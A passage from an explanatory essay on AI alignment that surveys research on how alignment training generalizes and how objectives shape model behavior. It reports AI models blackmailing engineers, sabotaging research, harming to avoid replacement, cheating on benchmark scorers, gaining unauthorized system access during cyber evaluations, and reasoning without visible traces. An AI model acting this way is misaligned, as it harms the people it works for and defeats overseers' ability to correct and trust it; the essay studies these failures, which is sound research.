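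Some of Barnett's readers questioned the reply, asking how anyone knows that a language model only predicts human preferences and has none of its own. One knew of no evidence about models' inner workings that would justify saying so with confidence. Vojta Kovarik, who broadly sides with MIRI, granted that current models care about people's preferences in some sense, but said the question is whether they care robustly. A system that did would care about nothing else, would extend its preferences correctly to new situations, and would keep them under much stronger optimization or over a long run. He said he would become more optimistic if models could resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions, without extra filters. This framing is more useful because researchers can measure how a model's behavior changes across situations.

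Yudkowsky also thinks that ordinary human morality is the wrong goal to give a very powerful AI. He would prefer goals such as accepting correction or having little impact, which he says are missing from the training data because people don't have those values. A commenter replied that people write about these ideas, so a model can learn what they mean. That is probably right, but the data may still contain few examples of anyone acting on them.

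### How a written goal comes to govern behavior

A developer can't simply insert a sentence into a language model as its objective. The developer shapes the model's response to sentences in several stages, whose order and mixture vary:

1. In pretraining, a network learns to predict the next word (or part of a word) in an enormous body of text. It adjusts its parameters to maximize Σ log P(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁), where wₜ is the word at position t. It learns what people mean by "comfortable", and also how murderous computers behave in science fiction.
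2. The developer may then continue this training on documents that describe how the model should behave and why. Other models usually write these documents.
3. The network next learns from example conversations in which an assistant behaves as the developer wants. It is still learning to predict text.
4. Finally, the model attempts tasks, and a grader gives each attempt a score. Training makes high-scoring attempts more likely, which amounts to maximizing E[r(x, y)], where x is the request, y is what the model does in response, and r is the score.

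When a user later writes "keep the tenant comfortable", that sentence is an input like any other text, and the earlier stages have determined how the model's outputs depend on it. None of those stages defines a utility function over world states. LAGO converts an instruction into latent states that a planner can aim for, but here a designer has no such target to inspect unless the network has formed one that somebody can find.

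The score r comes closest to an explicit objective. Developers often build the grader from a pretrained language model, so what that model has learned about people helps define the objective. But the grader receives only a record of what the agent wrote and did, and any test results, so it can't distinguish a real apricot from a perfect wax copy, and neither could the observer with the reward button.

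### Which alignment training carries over

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied how training on one kind of situation affects behavior in another. Their main tests put a model in charge of tasks at a fictional organization, where it could blackmail an engineer, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes did such things. Almost all of these models' alignment training had consisted of ordinary chats without tools, which had been enough when people used models mainly for chat.

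Kutasov and colleagues concluded that this training hadn't covered the new situations, so the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining and treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story about an AI. Consistent with this, it behaved worse in one test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several sets of conversations and measured how often it chose the harmful option, averaged over the three kinds of scenario:

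| Added training data | Size in tokens | Harmful choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| An AI declines to do harm in scenarios like the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of scenarios, with the AI explaining its ethical reasons | 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| An AI advises a person who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

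A token is a word or part of a word. Every example in the second row showed the right action, but this alone helped little, and explaining the reasons helped much more. The advice data worked as well as a set 28 times larger, although it contained no scenario in which the AI itself had to act.

The advice data also improved results on a broad automated audit. Training on scenarios like the tests improved the test scores but did not reduce misbehavior on separate audits. Anthropic had trained an earlier release, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on such scenarios. That model almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

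Small details of the data had a large effect. Claude wrote the advice, then rewrote it to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should act and why. Without the rewriting, the rate of harmful choices was 19%. In a separate experiment, documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. In tests on a smaller model, the benefits of such documents lasted through later training with rewards. Models still gave different answers when asked what they believed than when asked what Claude believed. Kutasov and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had not fully identified with the character in the documents.

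*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) shows most directly how a written explanation can determine what a model learns from ambiguous examples. The researchers gave two copies of a small language model different documents about the same cheese preferences. One set attributed the preferences to a liking for affordable things, the other to a liking for American things. They then trained both copies on identical conversations about cheese. Afterward, the first copy preferred cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics and culture.

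This result is relevant to the wax apricots because the documents shifted the prior toward the intended reading. Both explanations of the cheese preferences were easy to put into words, though.

Li and colleagues also tried the method on a more serious problem, in which an AI email agent learns that its company may replace it and has a chance to do harm to prevent this. Training on documents and then on examples cut the rate of harmful behavior from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. Examples that included written reasoning, but without the documents, reduced it only to 48% and 14%. (With many more examples, the second model did about as well without the documents.)

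Li and colleagues also compared specifications with different amounts of explanation. A model trained on bare rules reinterpreted its safety rules to justify causing harm in 20% of cases. The rate fell to 12% when they added more detailed rules and to 2% when they explained the values behind the rules.

Other results are less encouraging. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that training a model on documents about misaligned AI made its behavior worse in situations close to those documents, but most of the effect disappeared after the model learned to reason. In more realistic chat and agent tests, it made little difference whether the documents described aligned or misaligned AI. Li and colleagues followed their documents with examples of matching behavior, which may partly explain why their results differ.

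Removing bad examples is unreliable too. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, traced blackmail and confusion about dates in a version of Google's Gemini to the model that had written its training examples. For some small sets of prompts, having a different model write the responses removed the unwanted behavior, but deleting those prompts and their responses did not. The remaining examples apparently still transmitted the behavior, and nobody has identified which of their features are responsible.

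Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the findings of Kutasov and colleagues, who also work at Anthropic. They tried many datasets, including an obvious one that failed, and kept those that did well on tests unlike the training data. They say they don't fully understand why the successful ones work. So developers can find training that generalizes, but only by trial and error, and only for behavior that their tests can detect.

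AI agents can now do some of this searching. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude agents devise training methods to reduce ten problems, such as deception and telling users what they want to hear. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not optimized for, in longer audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods outperformed those from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. All ten problems already had public benchmarks, which goals like the tenant's comfort lack.

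### Why corrections may spread only partly

A theory of generalization would ideally predict which training carries over to new situations. *Training for Alignment* (Gao and Wolitzky, 2026) offers a simple economic model that covers children, employees and AI. A trainer prescribes actions in some situations. The agent takes the prescribed actions in those situations and acts on its own bias in all others, but the training changes that bias. The agent chooses its new bias as a compromise, to keep its losses low by the standards of both the old bias and the new one.

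In an example with squared losses, people want every room at 21 °C, but an AI is inclined to heat rooms to 25 °C. The trainer can prescribe the temperature in half of the rooms, and the AI gives its old and new biases equal weight.

| Temperature in trained rooms | Temperature in other rooms | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 21 °C | 23 °C | 2.0 |
| 20.2 °C | 22.6 °C | 1.6 |

The AI settles halfway between its old inclination and the prescribed temperature. The trainer therefore does better by overcorrecting, since making the trained rooms slightly too cold brings the other rooms closer to 21 °C. Gao and Wolitzky proved that optimal training involves overcorrection when the trainer knows which biases are possible and perfect alignment is among them. If the bias could take any form, the trainer gains nothing from generalization and should choose situations only for the direct benefit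 of correcting them. Under more pessimistic assumptions, it can be best not to train at all.

In newer work on real models, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which pressures make a trait more common during training with rewards. *Broadening the training set for alignment* proposes the more direct remedy of training on a wider range of decisions, including whether to escape human control and how to run the world if the chance arises. It warns that this could backfire if the training amounts to lying to a highly intelligent system.

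### Satisfying the scorer

Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit flawed rewards. In many tasks, a program grades the result, and a model can sometimes get a high score without doing what the user asked. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, give the example of a model that writes faster code that passes every test supplied but fails on an input nobody tested. A model can produce such code just by optimizing for incomplete tests, without intending to deceive anyone.

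Capable agents sometimes go further and exploit the scoring itself. Chen and colleagues used benchmarks to score Claude agents' methods, and Claude tried to cheat 2.4% of the time, according to Four Signals' *Anthropic’s Claude fixed all 10 alignment failures* (2026). That figure comes without a definition of cheating, so it is only a rough guide. But Claude could hardly have misunderstood the stated task, which was to make another model safer.

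Agents have also caused harm outside their tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations, and a fourth in which a model took unauthorized actions on the internet. The testers had deliberately switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and in the first three cases a configuration error had given the models internet access. Anthropic blames its operational security and two alignment problems that are not failures to understand words: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

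One commenter on Barnett's essay suggested making systems write out their reasoning in ordinary language, so that people could see what the systems were trying to do. This has helped, but it may be getting less reliable. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

### Many requirements instead of one objective

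Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose writing many specific requirements instead of trying to capture an intention in a single objective. They would train a system on some of the requirements and test whether it also meets others it has never seen. They treat alignment as a question of generalization, like whether a student who has practiced on old exams can do well on a new one.

They motivate this with self-driving cars. A developer can train a car to imitate human drivers, but a low average imitation error may hide large errors in the situations that matter most. Suppose one situation in 10,000 is hazardous. Model A's error is 0.01 lower than model B's in ordinary driving but 5 higher in hazardous situations. A's average error is lower by about 0.0095, so training to minimize average error would select A, the more dangerous model.

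Each requirement, which they call a proxy, has three parts:

- a loss function ℓ, which scores the system's behavior
- a distribution D of situations in which the requirement matters
- a threshold τ, the highest average loss that is acceptable.

If T is the distribution from which the requirements come, the aim is to find a system h that minimizes the probability of violating a randomly chosen one:

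P[ E[ℓ(h, x)] > τ ], with (ℓ, D, τ) drawn from T and x drawn from D.

A system gets no extra credit for exceeding a requirement, so Model A can't make up for its failures in hazardous situations by imitating ordinary driving more closely. The developer can also give hazards a large weight, however rare they are on the road.

To check a finished system, a tester draws new requirements at random and new situations for each, and accepts the system only if its average loss stays within the threshold on every requirement. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua proved how many tests are enough. If losses are between 0 and 1, a system that exceeds its threshold by more than 0.1 on over 5% of all requirements has at most a 5% chance of passing a test with 120 requirements and 35 situations for each. To detect violations of one requirement in 1,000 with the same confidence, the tester would need nearly 6,000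 requirements. The proof holds however the system works, but the tester must not use the results to adjust the system and then count the same tests again.

They also describe a way to train for many requirements at once. In each round, a learner trains a model on a weighted mixture of the requirements, and the algorithm increases the weight of those the model does badly on. The final system picks one of the resulting models at random each time it runs. This system will meet all the training requirements if a single model could meet every requirement with some slack and the learner always finds a nearly optimal model for the current weights.

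Both assumptions are strong. With 100 requirements and a learner that beats the thresholds by a weighted average of 0.1, the theorem shows that about 24,000 rounds are enough for 95% confidence, and each round trains a model. Fewer may be enough in practice. The guarantee covers only the average over the models, so a few of them could be dangerous, and it doesn't extend to requirements outside the training set. The main question that Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open is when success on some requirements implies success on others.

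Whether or not this removes the need for a goal over world states, it means that nobody has to write one utility function or find one variable inside a model. For the apricot, a designer could write separate requirements for photographing the object, weighing it and cutting it open. A system that had learned to produce a convincing picture would fail the weighing test, even if that test was not part of its training. Requirements can also use staged situations in which the designer knows the truth, such as a plate where she has put a wax copy.

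But every requirement has to compute its loss from something that a person or a program can check. The goal "Pass every check that people could devise" therefore meets every requirement in both the training set and the test set. In the SmartVault, nobody could write a requirement about a theft that leaves no trace people understand. Under this framework, people have to decide which requirements represent the intention instead of which variable the goal refers to, and this is just as difficult in the hard cases. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua acknowledge that all their guarantees depend on the chosen distribution of requirements. They suggest having an AI propose requirements, but warn that it may share blind spots with the system it tests.

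As with probes, a powerful search can also reach states that the tester's fixed distributions almost never produce, so meeting 95% of requirements in sampled situations is weak evidence that they will be met in situations the agent itself creates.

### Whether good behavior needs a goal

Perhaps an AI can behave well without any goal over world states. An honest accountant doesn't lie, but she isn't trying to maximize the total honesty in the world. An AI could similarly follow standards of conduct for its own actions, such as telling the truth, staying within its permissions and asking when an instruction is unclear. Its developer would train it to recognize good conduct in many situations and would never need to score whole futures.

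The advice experiment supports this view, because training on reasons for good conduct changed how Claude acted in quite different settings. Current models also support it. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for Anthropic staff, evhub (2025) judges most of them to be pretty well aligned but remains very worried about future models. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith (2025) also starts with conduct, by making sure that an AI follows instructions in contexts where it would have no real chance of going rogue successfully. The harder part is to extend this to contexts where it would have one.

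Standards of conduct work best when each action is short and someone can judge it. They work less well for long autonomous tasks, such as keeping a tenant comfortable all winter on a fixed budget. An AI given this task must decide whether to repair the boiler now or wait, how much to spend on insulation, and whether the tenant is away or just quiet. Many plans would be honest and permitted, but some of them would leave her cold. To choose among them, the AI has to predict the results of each and compare them. Whatever it uses for that comparison serves as a utility function, even if nobody wrote one down.

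It could make the comparison by asking a language model which predicted outcome is better for the tenant, as Barnett suggests. That would probably work well for familiar choices, but a search over thousands of plans could again pick plans whose descriptions make them sound better than they are.

Small lapses also add up over long tasks, as errors in the robot arm's model do over a shift. A person who approves every important step can catch some of these lapses. But to judge plans for the boiler, that person would need to know how each one would affect the tenant's winter, which the AI was supposed to predict.
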